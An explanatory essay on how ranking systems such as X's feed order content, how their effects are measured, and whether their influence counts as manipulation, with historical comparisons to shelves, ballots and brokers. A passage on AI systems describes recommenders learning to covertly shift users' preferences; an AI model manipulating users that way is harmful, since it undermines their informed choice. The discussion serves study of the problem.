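# Manipulation by Recommender and Ranking Systems, and How It Differs from Older Forms of Persuasion

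## How does a ranking system decide what a person sees first?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders options for a user, usually by predicting how that user will respond to each one. Online shops use recommender systems to arrange products, social networks to fill feeds, and dating apps to choose which profile to show next. When the order matters most, as on a page of search results, the software is more often called a "ranking system". These systems are hard to avoid because nobody can look through several million products or posts, so something has to choose which ones a person sees first.

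Whoever controls what people see first has some influence over what they buy, read and believe, and critics of the large platforms often call this influence manipulation. But shopkeepers, advertisers and matchmakers influenced choices long before ranking software existed, and some of them were manipulative too. Judging a complaint about a platform therefore requires comparing what people chose with what they would have chosen if the software had ordered things differently, or if there had been no platform at all. To make that comparison, we need to know roughly how the software works and what would count as evidence of an effect.

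### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

Companies seldom publish how they rank content, but the social network X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its For You feed, the app's default screen, along with a document describing the software (X, 2026). On 13 August 2026, the company added the numerical settings that determine how much each kind of user response counts, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

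When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent ones from accounts the user follows, and others come from accounts the user doesn't follow. To find the second group, the software converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers of the same length, then keeps the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post explaining the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts.

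Next, a neural network estimates how likely the user is to like each remaining post, reply to it, share it, follow its author, hide it, report it and so on, making about sixty estimates per post. X's network bases these estimates on the user's past likes, replies and shares. AFP's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) explains that social feeds in general may also use facts such as a person's age, job, location and marital status.

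Sixty estimates do not make an order, so the software has to boil them down to one number per post. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability of action 1) + (weight₂ × probability of action 2) + …

Actions the company welcomes have positive weights. Hiding, blocking and reporting have negative ones.

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a feed ranks two posts for one user: a friend's photograph of her garden and a stranger's angry complaint about cyclists. The feed predicts only three actions, with weights of 1 for a like, −3 for hiding the post, and 2 for a reply. Then someone at the company raises the weight for a reply to 5.

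| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of hiding | Score if a reply weighs 2 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden photograph | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Complaint about cyclists | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

With the lower weight, the garden post scores 0.20 + 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.21 and comes first. With the higher weight, the complaint scores 0.08 + 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.32 and overtakes it. The complaint ranks first at any reply weight above 3.75. The user's tastes, the posts and the predictions are the same in both cases, and the company has changed only how much it values a reply.

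X has made a change of this type. In August, its normal weight for a reply was 5, but the code raised it to 20 for original posts when the user and the poster follow each other. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that this lifts only the friends' posts that the user will probably answer.

After scoring the posts, the software adjusts the scores before sorting. In the August settings, a second post by the same author kept only 62.5% of its score and a third kept 43.75%, which stopped one busy account from filling the screen. Posts from strangers kept 75%. The software could also lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place to help it find an audience. It then selected fifty posts, checked them a last time for spam and violence, and showed up to thirty-five. It placed advertisements between the posts, sometimes moving ordinary posts so that each ad appeared next to suitable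 ones.

The user then responds or scrolls past, and the system uses that behaviour in its next round of predictions. This creates a feedback loop, because the system's choices shape the behaviour it learns from. X's formula scores each post on the user's likely response to that post. A system could also plan over many rounds, which raises the harder question of whether it would learn people's tastes or change them.

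### Reading the published weights

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists many of the August weights. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and sharing a post by copying its link 20. "Not interested" had a weight of −43.2, muting the author −58.8, and reporting the post −234.

The weights multiply the chance that this one viewer will act, not a count of what other people have done. Some readers of the code have mistaken them for points that a post collects. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) puts replies at "around 5 points per action", and others divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov reports that X's engineers added a note the day after the release to clarify what the weights multiply, and explained that a report is on average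 more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. The weight on reports is large so that such a rare event can affect the score.

The weights also change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick reviews each release with the help of an AI model, and by early December 2026 his figures were 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". Any list of weights therefore describes one platform for only a few weeks.

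X's published code is good evidence for the general shape of the ranking process, but weaker evidence for what a particular user saw on a particular day. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called a release from before August "redacted" and said that outsiders could not really audit anything with it. The August release partly addressed his criticism by including the weights. But Mick found that the code for a new penalty on posts that fish for replies depends on a switch that X has not published, so he could not tell whether the penalty was on.

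### What the score is for, and who pays

A ranking system's objective is the quantity that a company builds the system to increase. Most ranking software follows the steps above, but the objective depends on the business.

A shop wants sales, or profit on sales. Suppose a customer has a 4% chance of buying a kettle that earns the shop $5 and a 3% chance of buying another that earns it $10. The first kettle earns the shop an average of 20 cents each time it appears, and the second earns 30 cents. A shop that ranks by expected profit therefore puts the second kettle first, even though the customer is less likely to buy it. On a marketplace, where independent sellers offer the goods, sellers usually pay the platform a commission, and many also buy sponsored listings, which are paid places in the ranked list.

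In an ad auction the advertisers pay, often only when somebody clicks. The software therefore cares about the bid and the chance of a click together. An advertiser who offers $2 a click for an ad that 1% of viewers will click is worth 2 cents a showing. One who offers 50 cents for an ad that 5% will click is worth 2.5 cents, and wins. (Real auctions often adjust for the quality of the ad too.)

Social feeds are mostly free to users and funded by advertising. Their ranking systems usually optimise for engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Messing explains in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that engaging posts raise revenue indirectly, by keeping people on the site, where they see more ads. Critics worry that ranking for engagement favours sensational and divisive posts. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker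 and colleagues (2026) set out to address this concern with a large experiment.

Dating apps differ from most ranking systems because the people being ranked also have to choose the user. If a user has a 50% chance of liking a very popular profile, and its owner has a 1% chance of liking the user back, the chance of a match is 0.5%. If each has a 20% chance of liking the other, it is 4%. An app that aims at matches therefore has to predict both people's choices. It also has to spread attention around, since a person at the top of everyone's list would get more messages than anyone could answer. The daters themselves usually pay, through subscriptions or for extra visibility, which gives the company an awkward incentive because a couple who pair off for good no longer need the app.

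### What would count as evidence of an effect

Suppose the novel at the top of a bookshop's page sells 100 copies a day and the novel in tenth place sells 10. The top spot may not explain the difference, because the software put the first novel there after predicting that people would buy it. If the prediction was good, that novel would sell more even if nobody paid attention to the order. Now suppose the shop swaps the two books and the first novel still sells 70 copies from tenth place. Then its place accounted for 30 of the 100 sales and its appeal for the other 70. Those 30 sales are a position effect, which is the change in attention or choice caused by an option's place in the list, with the option itself held fixed. Experimenters have measured such effects in real shops and search pages. Ordinary sales records can't reveal them, and the feedback loop makes them harder to detect, since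 the software learns from data in which sales that came from the top spot look like popularity.

The platform effect is the difference in an outcome between the actual ranking and a baseline, which is the alternative chosen for comparison. Its size depends on the baseline. Suppose 30 of every 100 posts in someone's ranked feed attack the other political party. If the same feed in time order would contain 24, the ranking adds 6. If a random sample of everything on the network would contain 10, the ranking adds 20. If the baseline is no social network at all, the effect is 30 minus whatever attacks the person would have heard from television and neighbours instead. Each figure is correct for its baseline, and many disputes about platforms arise because people have not said which baseline they are using.

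Even with a clear baseline, a simple comparison can mislead. A novel ranked tenth might sell well because a film of it came out that week. People who choose a time-ordered feed probably differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their opinions. Experimenters can avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to rankings, which makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must then come from what the experimenter changed.

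Stray and colleagues tested alternative rankings using a browser extension that could rearrange, add or remove posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. Participants installed the extension, which ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 2,729 people to keep each platform's default ranking and between 1,312 and 1,444 people to each of five alternatives meant to improve political life, for instance by promoting posts that both parties would value. Because the default ranking was the baseline, the experiment can show what happens when a feed departs from the default, but not how the default affects people compared with having no feed.

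Dropouts can bias any such study, because if one ranking drives away more people of a certain kind, the groups are no longer alike. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, Stray and colleagues analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. They checked for this bias and found no sign of it.

Experimenters usually compare everyone randomly assigned to one group with everyone assigned to another, whatever those people went on to see. This keeps the comparison fair, because people who actually look at a changed feed are not a random selection. It also makes the measured effect smaller. If a new ranking moves opinion by 5 points among those who see it, but only 40% of the group do, the group's average moves by 2. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, not on phones, which is one reason Stray and colleagues expect a change by the platforms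 themselves to have a larger effect.

Researchers can report the size of an effect in several units. If the share of shoppers who buy rises from 4% to 5%, it has risen by one percentage point, or by 25 percent. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds far more impressive. For attitudes, which have no natural unit, researchers often use the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people spread around the average. Men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres, so a shift of 0.03 standard deviations would be about 2 millimetres.

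In the experiment's main result, the alternative rankings together reduced an index of affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, by about 0.03 standard deviations. If the index follows a bell curve, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. On one component of the index, a 100-degree warmth scale, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average growth of 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past few decades, so the reduction would equal about two and a half years of growth.

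## When does influence count as manipulation rather than persuasion?

A randomised experiment can show that a ranking changed what people chose. Whether the ranking manipulated them also depends on how it changed their choices, and philosophers disagree about which ways of changing a person's mind count as manipulation.

We can compare their answers using the shop that sells two kettles and ranks them by expected profit. It lists the more profitable kettle first and labels it "recommended". Suppose 100 people a day now buy that kettle, and 20 of them would have bought the other if the shop had shown the two in random order without a label. Has the shop manipulated those 20 people?

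### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion influences a person by giving them information or reasons to weigh. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late in summer. She can argue that customers shop later on long evenings, so the staff would earn more commission. If that fails, she can offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion, since the staff understand what she is doing and can still refuse. Threatening to sack anyone who goes home on time would be coercion, because it would leave them only one acceptable option.

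Staff who stay because of a threat still know why they stayed. Manipulation differs from both persuasion and coercion because it interferes with how a person decides, by bypassing their judgement or exploiting a weakness in it. Philosophers refine this rough definition in incompatible ways, disagreeing, for instance, on whether manipulation has to be hidden, intended or harmful.

Listing one kettle first steers buyers by making that kettle easier to reach. It gives them no reason to prefer it, and the other kettle stays on sale. Labeling the first kettle "recommended" does more, because most buyers will read the label as a reason to prefer it.

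### Bypassing, tricking and pressing

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys the debate. Some accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The clearest example would be subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine and a message too quick to notice could make you buy a drink without any reasoning on your part. Taken strictly, this definition excludes nearly everything people call manipulation, because the target of a guilt trip or an exaggerated sales pitch does think before acting. Broadening it to cover any influence that isn't rational includes too much. A man who wears a good suit to an interview hopes to make an impression, even though one day's clothes are poor evidence of what he is like at work, and few people would call this manipulation.

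Defenders of the view that manipulation bypasses reason can widen "reason" to include fitting emotions, but then they must say which emotional appeals are fitting, and that is close to the original question. Some recent versions drop the idea of bypassing. Massimo Renzo, for example, holds that a manipulator uses the target's reasoning and intentionally interferes with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has. This seems more plausible, though it leaves open which reasons count. Someone buying a kettle may have one set of reasons given her beliefs about kettles and another given the facts.

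On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion, or attention to something that doesn't matter. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who talks Othello into a murderous jealousy. The account suits ranked lists well because lists direct attention. Noggle (2018), in *Manipulation, salience, and nudges*, argues that making a fact more prominent is manipulative when its prominence exceeds its importance for the decision, but that merely highlighting something true and important is not.

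Nagging is a problem for this account. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening for a month tricks nobody, and the parent who finally buys it may have no false beliefs. Noggle responds with a broader theory, which he defends in a 2025 book and summarises in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). He argues that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that giving in to pressure against one's better judgement is a mistake, as a false belief is. This covers a parent who still thinks the phone is a bad idea, but it doesn't obviously cover one who decides, perhaps rightly, that a quiet evening is worth the money.

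Other philosophers think that pressure can be manipulative in itself. In an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, intimidated but unconvinced, agrees to take it. The doctor hasn't given the patient a good reason, but hasn't forced the patient either. Because misdirection can work without any pressure, most defenders of this view claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. One could define manipulation as trickery or pressure, but that wouldn't explain what the two have in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition will work and that an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clear cases.

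### Hidden influence and careless influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally imposing a hidden influence on someone's decisions, typically by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. In their view, targeting one person's particular weakness makes the manipulation worse, but an influence that treats everyone alike can also be manipulative.

Susser and colleagues describe someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink, and compare two groups of her friends. One group parades fine martinis in front of her. The other knows that she worries about her weight, and shares articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, without telling her why. Susser and colleagues argue that only the second group manipulates her, even though she makes a better decision as a result.

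Nobody knows everything that shapes a decision, so this account needs a limit on what counts as hidden. Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden when it violates assumptions that people can normally rely on. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet assumes that health officials want to put her off smoking. If she is right, the influence isn't hidden, even if she knows nothing about the psychology of disgust. It would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials to drive smokers towards drink.

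Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, uses two cases to argue that manipulation need not be hidden. In the first, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She cancels the trip out of guilt, although his tactic may be obvious to her. In the second, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is getting them and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

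Susser and colleagues discuss guilt trips like the father's, and reply that a person who knows about an influence can weigh it along with everything else. They call it coercion if she can't resist the influence, and persuasion by bad reasons if she can but doesn't. This reply fits the father better than the advertisements, since knowing how an advertisement works doesn't necessarily stop it from affecting someone.

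Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on the target rather than the manipulator. On that account, a salesman whose trick the customer sees through has not manipulated anyone, though he did exactly what he does to every other customer. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this objection because they distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to succeed. The concept of manipulative practices is more useful for judging a platform, because investigators can examine a design without establishing what each user was thinking.

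Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, proposes that manipulation is careless influence rather than hidden influence. A manipulator wants somebody to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. Klenk compares this with bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, since a bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether a claim is true or false. Whether influence is manipulative therefore depends on why the influencer chose the method. Suppose a meditation app sends reminders through the day. The reminders are manipulative if the designers chose them because they keep people opening the app, and would have sent them even if they gave users no reason to meditate.

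By this standard, much ordinary selling is manipulation, and so is much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. The reply is consistent, but it means that critics of platforms, who mostly use the word to condemn, would still have to show what is wrong with the particular manipulation they have found.

### The recommended kettle

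In the original case, the shop chose the label only for profit, but buyers take it to mean that someone judged the kettle good. If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, this isn't manipulation, since buyers still read the page and compare. It isn't pressure either, because nobody nags or threatens. It is manipulation on the trickery, hidden-influence and carelessness accounts, but if the details change, a case can be manipulation on one of these accounts and not on another.

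| Version of the case | Trickery | Hidden influence | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop chose the label for profit alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The label is true, but the shop would have used it anyway | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |
| The buyer knows the rule and buys the kettle anyway | Mostly no | No | Yes |
| The shop chose the label for profit alone, and the buyer is glad afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |

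If the staff did test both kettles and this one boiled faster and lasted longer, the label is true, and a buyer who trusts it believes something true and important about the kettle. Little trickery is left, apart from any false belief about why the shop put that kettle first. The influence is still hidden if the shop conceals its rule, just as the friends' motive was hidden when they shared the articles about calories. The shop is also still careless, because it would have put the same label on a worse kettle that earned as much. It would not be careless if it used the label only because the kettle did well in the tests, however much profit it made.

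Now suppose a line under the label explains that the shop ranks by its own profit, and the buyer reads and understands it. She may still give the first kettle more attention than it deserves, which could count as mild trickery. The shop's motive hasn't changed, so on Klenk's account it still manipulates her. Disclosure therefore fully answers the complaint that the shop hides how it ranks products, but does almost nothing to answer the complaint about its motive.

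The buyer's later satisfaction doesn't change any of the three verdicts, because these accounts concern how she came to choose. It would matter on Anne Barnhill's version of the trickery account, which adds that manipulation typically works against the target's interests. It would also affect how much the manipulation matters. But her satisfaction is poor evidence that the shop served her well, since she never tried the other kettle.

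One verdict also depends on how shoppers understand the label, an empirical question that a survey could answer. If nearly everyone takes "recommended" to mean "we would like to sell you this", the label doesn't thwart any reliable assumption, and the influence isn't hidden even without the explanatory line. Elsewhere Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, people should name the feature of an influence that troubles them and ask whether it is objectionable. For the kettle, this means asking whether the label misleads buyers, whether the shop conceals its rule, and whether anyone at the shop cares if the kettle is good.

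### Something has to come first

A shop can answer complaints about its ranking by pointing out that every list has some order. Similarly, a cafeteria has to put some dish at eye level, and a surgeon who gives both the survival and death rates has to give one first. The argument is that if influence is unavoidable, choosing its direction can't be manipulation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He notices a rival for the job standing near the door and deliberately bumps him out of the carriage just as the door closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, a shop that ranks kettles has to put one of them first, but it doesn't have to pick the one that earns it the most.

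No order is neutral. An alphabetical list of kettles favours Acme over Zenith, and a random one favours whichever comes first. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (2022) describes the order of candidates on ballot papers as having a small, well-documented effect on how whole populations vote. So a position effect is not enough to prove manipulation. An election office that draws lots may give one candidate as large an advantage as an office that always lists the governing party first, but the two differ in how they choose the order and in what voters assume about it. An order can therefore be manipulative, even without a label, if somebody picks it to exploit people's habit of starting at the top and lets them believe that it reflects something else.

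### Looking for manipulation in a ranking system

Philosophers mostly have a human manipulator in mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how to recognise manipulation by software whose designers never wanted it to manipulate anyone. They describe four features that a definition might include (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and consider how to measure each, but they don't offer a definition themselves.

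**Incentive.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. If a video service rewards its software for every minute watched, the software may earn more by starting people on very long series, because someone who has watched six episodes often feels bound to finish. Investigators could look for such incentives by examining the objective and asking whether the system could increase it by changing the user, perhaps using a causal diagram. X's published weight for replies is evidence of this sort.

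Manipulation can also have sources other than a system's objective. The system can copy manipulative patterns from its training data, and a company that keeps retraining its software and adopting whichever version earns most creates an incentive that isn't written in the code. But a system with an incentive to manipulate may not act on it, because it may have too little data to learn how. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have had to explicitly demote clickbait and angry posts. They treat this as some evidence that ranking systems can learn to exploit people, but allow that the behaviour of users and publishers probably explains part of it.

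Carroll and colleagues define intent in a way that doesn't require a mind. In their sense, a system intends an effect if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. This distinguishes a steady pattern from an accident, such as when a system tries a random layout once and happens to mislead someone. One way to test for intent is to change the consequences of a behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes too. If a feed promotes angry posts, investigators could retrain a copy in a simulation where anger no longer brings replies. If the copy stops promoting angry posts, the original was promoting them because they brought replies. Few outsiders have the access to do this, and the result would be hard to interpret, since a feed that merely sorts posts by predicted replies would also change after retraining, although it hardly plans anything. Researchers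 haven't agreed on how much planning counts as intent.

Manipulation is hardest to distinguish from persuasion when no designer intended the result. For example, a shop may use software that tests many versions of its page and keeps those that increase profit. The software may label expensive kettles "recommended" only because that word sold more of them than "popular" did. If a manager had chosen the word for that reason, many people would say that the manager manipulated customers. One can hold that manipulation requires intention and that the software has none, or one can drop the requirement.

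A better option is to ask how much care people took. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get his way and be reckless about the means. That would cover a company that lets such software run without checking what it finds. And if a manager learns that the label works by misleading people and leaves it up, the company can no longer claim that nobody intended it. Klenk goes further and starts from the person affected. He argues that software without intentions can leave someone manipulated, provided that an injustice explains what she came to think or do.

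**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is an unreliable test, because they may be wrong about how the software works, and asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear how much they must know before the influence stops being covert. They might know that software chose the order but not what its objective is, or know the objective but not how the system learned to pursue it. An experiment would avoid some of these problems. A shop could show its ranking rule to a random half of its customers. If the kettle listed first lost most of its advantage among them, that advantage must have depended largely on customers not knowing the rule.

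Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. The woman with the baby advertisements is a problem for this view too, because she doesn't assent, but nobody forces her.

Testing for harm means comparing how a person fares with how she would have fared if the system had acted differently. As with any platform effect, the result depends on the baseline. Her former self is not a suitable baseline, because people change anyway and someone who reads the news ought to change some of her beliefs. Some researchers instead try to estimate the natural preference shift, which is how a user's preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence.

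Even if we could estimate perfectly how a person would have changed without the feed, we would still have to make a value judgement about whether that is the right standard. She might, for example, have grown more hostile to the other political party. To avoid such judgements, some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Under that definition, software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn the most would be manipulative, even though it is useful only because it changes the pupils.

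### Wishes about one's own wishes

If outsiders can't agree on which changes are harmful, perhaps users can decide for themselves. A man may enjoy watching short videos for hours but wish he didn't. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call such a wish a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on so many dishes. A recipe site that gradually brought about this change would benefit its user. People also care how their tastes change. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste for opera by listening to it, but object if a music service produces the same taste by quietly withholding everything else.

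Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so a platform has to learn what its users want to become. If it could predict how a recommendation would change someone, it could ask permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and take the answer into account. They also suggest asking people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed.

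But Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could also change these meta-preferences, and then change people's tastes with their full permission. They believe that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they leave open how easily a recommender could change them. Appealing to people's wishes about their meta-preferences doesn't help, since a recommender could influence those wishes too. Approval given afterwards is especially weak evidence, because the change has already shaped the person who gives it.

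People who live under oppression face a harsher version of this problem when they come to want no more than their oppression allows. Klenk draws on the debate about such cases for his view that a state of mind counts as manipulated because of its history, whatever its content. If he is right, asking people what they want is never enough to tell whether they have been manipulated, because one also has to ask how they came to want it.

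There are also practical obstacles. A platform that earns money from people's time has little reason to find out how much time they want to spend on it. And some wishes people have about themselves should not be supported, such as a wish to hate their neighbours more.

Users' wishes can still serve as evidence, though they are stronger evidence against a feed than in its favor. If people said in January that they wanted to see less celebrity gossip, and the feed showed them more until they stopped minding, their earlier answers count against the feed much more than their later contentment counts for it. Experimenters could also check whether a ranking has shaped users' wishes by randomly assigning new users to different feeds and asking each group some months later what they would like to want. If the groups' answers differed by more than chance would explain, those answers could not serve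 as an independent standard for judging the feeds.

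## What persuasion was there before, and what is ranking software said to add?

Researchers have measured how much shelf positions, ballot order and estate agents' advice change what people do. Their figures help show how large an influence must be to count as unusual. Shops were already doing some of the things that critics now blame on software, such as selling the best shelf positions and making prices hard to compare.

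### The supermarket shelf

Drèze, Hoch and Purk (1994), in *Shelf Management and Space Elasticity*, ran experiments with Dominick's Finer Foods, a supermarket chain in Chicago. For each type of product, they randomly assigned sixty stores to keep the usual shelf layout or switch to a new one. Shoppers had about four weeks to get used to a new layout, and then the researchers recorded sales for sixteen weeks.

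They estimated that moving a product from the worst height to the best, a little below eye level, would raise its sales by 39% on average, and that moving it from the worst spot on the whole display to the best, counting horizontal position as well, would raise them by 59%. The estimates come from a statistical model that allows for each brand's own popularity. Canned soups provided a check on the model, which rated the bottom shelf the worst even though the best sellers sat there for practical reasons.

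The shop gains much less than the product in the best spot, because only one product can have that spot and much of its gain comes from sales its neighbours lose. Drèze and colleagues thought most supermarkets could expect better layouts to raise sales of a type of product by only 4–5%. A ranked list could work the same way, strongly affecting which sellers succeed while hardly changing how much people buy overall.

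One of the experiments deliberately made shopping harder. The chain had displayed each brand's packs of toilet paper together, which made it easy to compare sizes, and the small packs were often cheaper because stores discounted them more. The researchers grouped the packs by size instead, so shoppers had to walk 12 to 16 feet to compare two sizes of the same brand. Sales and profits rose by 5%, and the gain lasted about ten months, until new products forced another change. Nobody lied to the shoppers, but the layout was meant to work by discouraging a comparison that would have helped them, which would count as manipulation under several of the philosophers' accounts.

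When the researchers put the soups in alphabetical order to make shopping easier, soup sales fell by 6%. Shoppers may have found what they wanted too quickly to buy anything on impulse, but the researchers admit that they can't really explain the drop. They also interviewed frequent shoppers about the soup and cereal shelves. In the rearranged stores, only about 10% had noticed any change, though the new layout was six months old.

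Manufacturers paid for good places on store shelves. Many supermarkets charged a "slotting allowance" to stock a new product, which they said covered the cost of adding it. Cigarette makers signed long-term agreements to rent shelf space, and the leading maker paid more rent and got a disproportionate share of the shelf. More space seems to have been worth less than a better spot. *Shelf space elasticity* (Eisend, 2014) combined 1,268 estimates and found that 10% more space brings about 1.7% more sales on average. The effect was largest for things people buy on impulse.

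### Names on a ballot

Until 1975, California law put the incumbent first on the ballot in most statewide elections. The state's supreme court struck down that rule, and officials now draw the letters of the alphabet at random to set the order of candidates. That order applies in the first of 80 districts, and in each later district the name at the top moves to the bottom.

Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this lottery to study 473 candidates between 1978 and 2002. They compared each candidate's vote share in districts that listed that candidate first with the share in all other districts.

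| Candidate | Gain from first place in general elections (percentage points) | Gain in primaries (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

In general elections, being listed first on the ballot had no detectable effect for candidates from the two big parties. In primaries, where voters choose a party's candidate, it helped almost everyone, and Ho and Imai calculated that the order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the races. Their explanation is that a party label saves voters the effort of reading about each candidate, but can't help them choose in a primary, where all the candidates for a nomination share the same label. If that is right, ranking software should have most influence where people know little about the options and see little difference between them.

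In an earlier analysis, being listed first on the ballot rather than last appeared to gain George W. Bush 9.5 percentage points in California in 2000. But officials draw the letters only once per election and then rotate the names from north to south, and the districts that listed Bush first happened to contain more Republicans. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other positions, his gain shrank to about one point, which could easily be chance. Even when the lottery is real, analysing it as if officials had drawn a new order in every district can give misleading results.

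The people who control the order of candidates on a ballot have sometimes had a stake in the result. Miller (2010), in *Election by Lottery*, notes that some states list the incumbent or the incumbent's party first, or let a local election official design the ballot.

### Advice from someone with a commission

People hire an estate agent partly for advice, which a supermarket shelf doesn't give. Suppose an agent keeps 1.5% of the sale price, and waiting two more weeks would raise that price by $10,000. She would earn another $150 for those two weeks of phone calls and viewings, so she may well advise the seller to take the offer he has.

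Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared houses that real estate agents sold for clients with houses they sold for themselves. After controlling for recorded differences between the houses, the agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more, or $11,100 on a $300,000 house, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

Bad advice is a plausible explanation, but agents' houses may also be better kept in ways that databases don't record, and agents may be more patient sellers. The gap was wider where agents had a larger knowledge advantage over their clients, which fits bad advice better than the other explanations.

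Buyers have a similar problem. Calo (2014) points out in *Digital Market Manipulation* that a buyer's agent usually takes a share of the commission, so the agent earns more if the buyer pays more. The agent also knows how much the buyer can afford. Some places therefore legally require the agent to deal fairly with the buyer.

An estate agent's client takes the agent's advice as a judgement about what is good for him, much as a shopper does with a "recommended" kettle. A platform that recommends whatever pays it best has the same conflict of interest as the agent, so the conflict alone doesn't show that software has made anything worse.

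### Matchmakers and suitors

Marriage brokers were often paid only if a wedding took place, which gave them a reason to praise all their clients. In a joke from Sigmund Freud's 1905 book on jokes, a broker brings an assistant to echo his praise of a bride. When the broker admits that she has a slight hump, the assistant exaggerates that too.

Judges took the problem more seriously. English courts had refused since the 1690s to enforce contracts that paid someone for arranging a marriage, partly because such contracts encouraged deceit and unsuitable matches. In *Duval v. Wellman* (1891), a widow had paid a matrimonial agent $50 for introductions and would have owed another $50 if she married one of the men. New York's highest court treated the contract as void and allowed recovery of the money she had paid.

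Parents who arrange marriages can have interests of their own too. *Love and Money by Parental Matchmaking* (Huang, Jin and Xu, 2012) argues that parents care more than their children do about a partner's income, because the family can share the money but not the affection. An early-1990s survey of urban Chinese couples supports this, but can't prove it, since families in which parents choose probably differ from other families in many ways.

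People also misrepresented themselves without help from a broker. In 1975 the psychologists Mark Zanna and Susan Pack reported an experiment in which women students described themselves to a man they expected to meet. If he seemed desirable, they described themselves as closer to his ideal woman, whether traditional or the opposite. In *Lying to Get a Date* (1999), Rowatt, Cunningham and Druen found that people said they were more willing to lie to a good-looking prospective date about matters such as income and past relationships.

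These experiments show that people adjust the truth to suit their audience, but not how often this changed whom anyone dated, let alone married. There is no figure for courtship comparable to the 59% from the supermarket shelf. Dating apps plainly didn't introduce deception, but without such a figure it is hard to say whether they have made it worse.

### Do sellers create the wants they satisfy?

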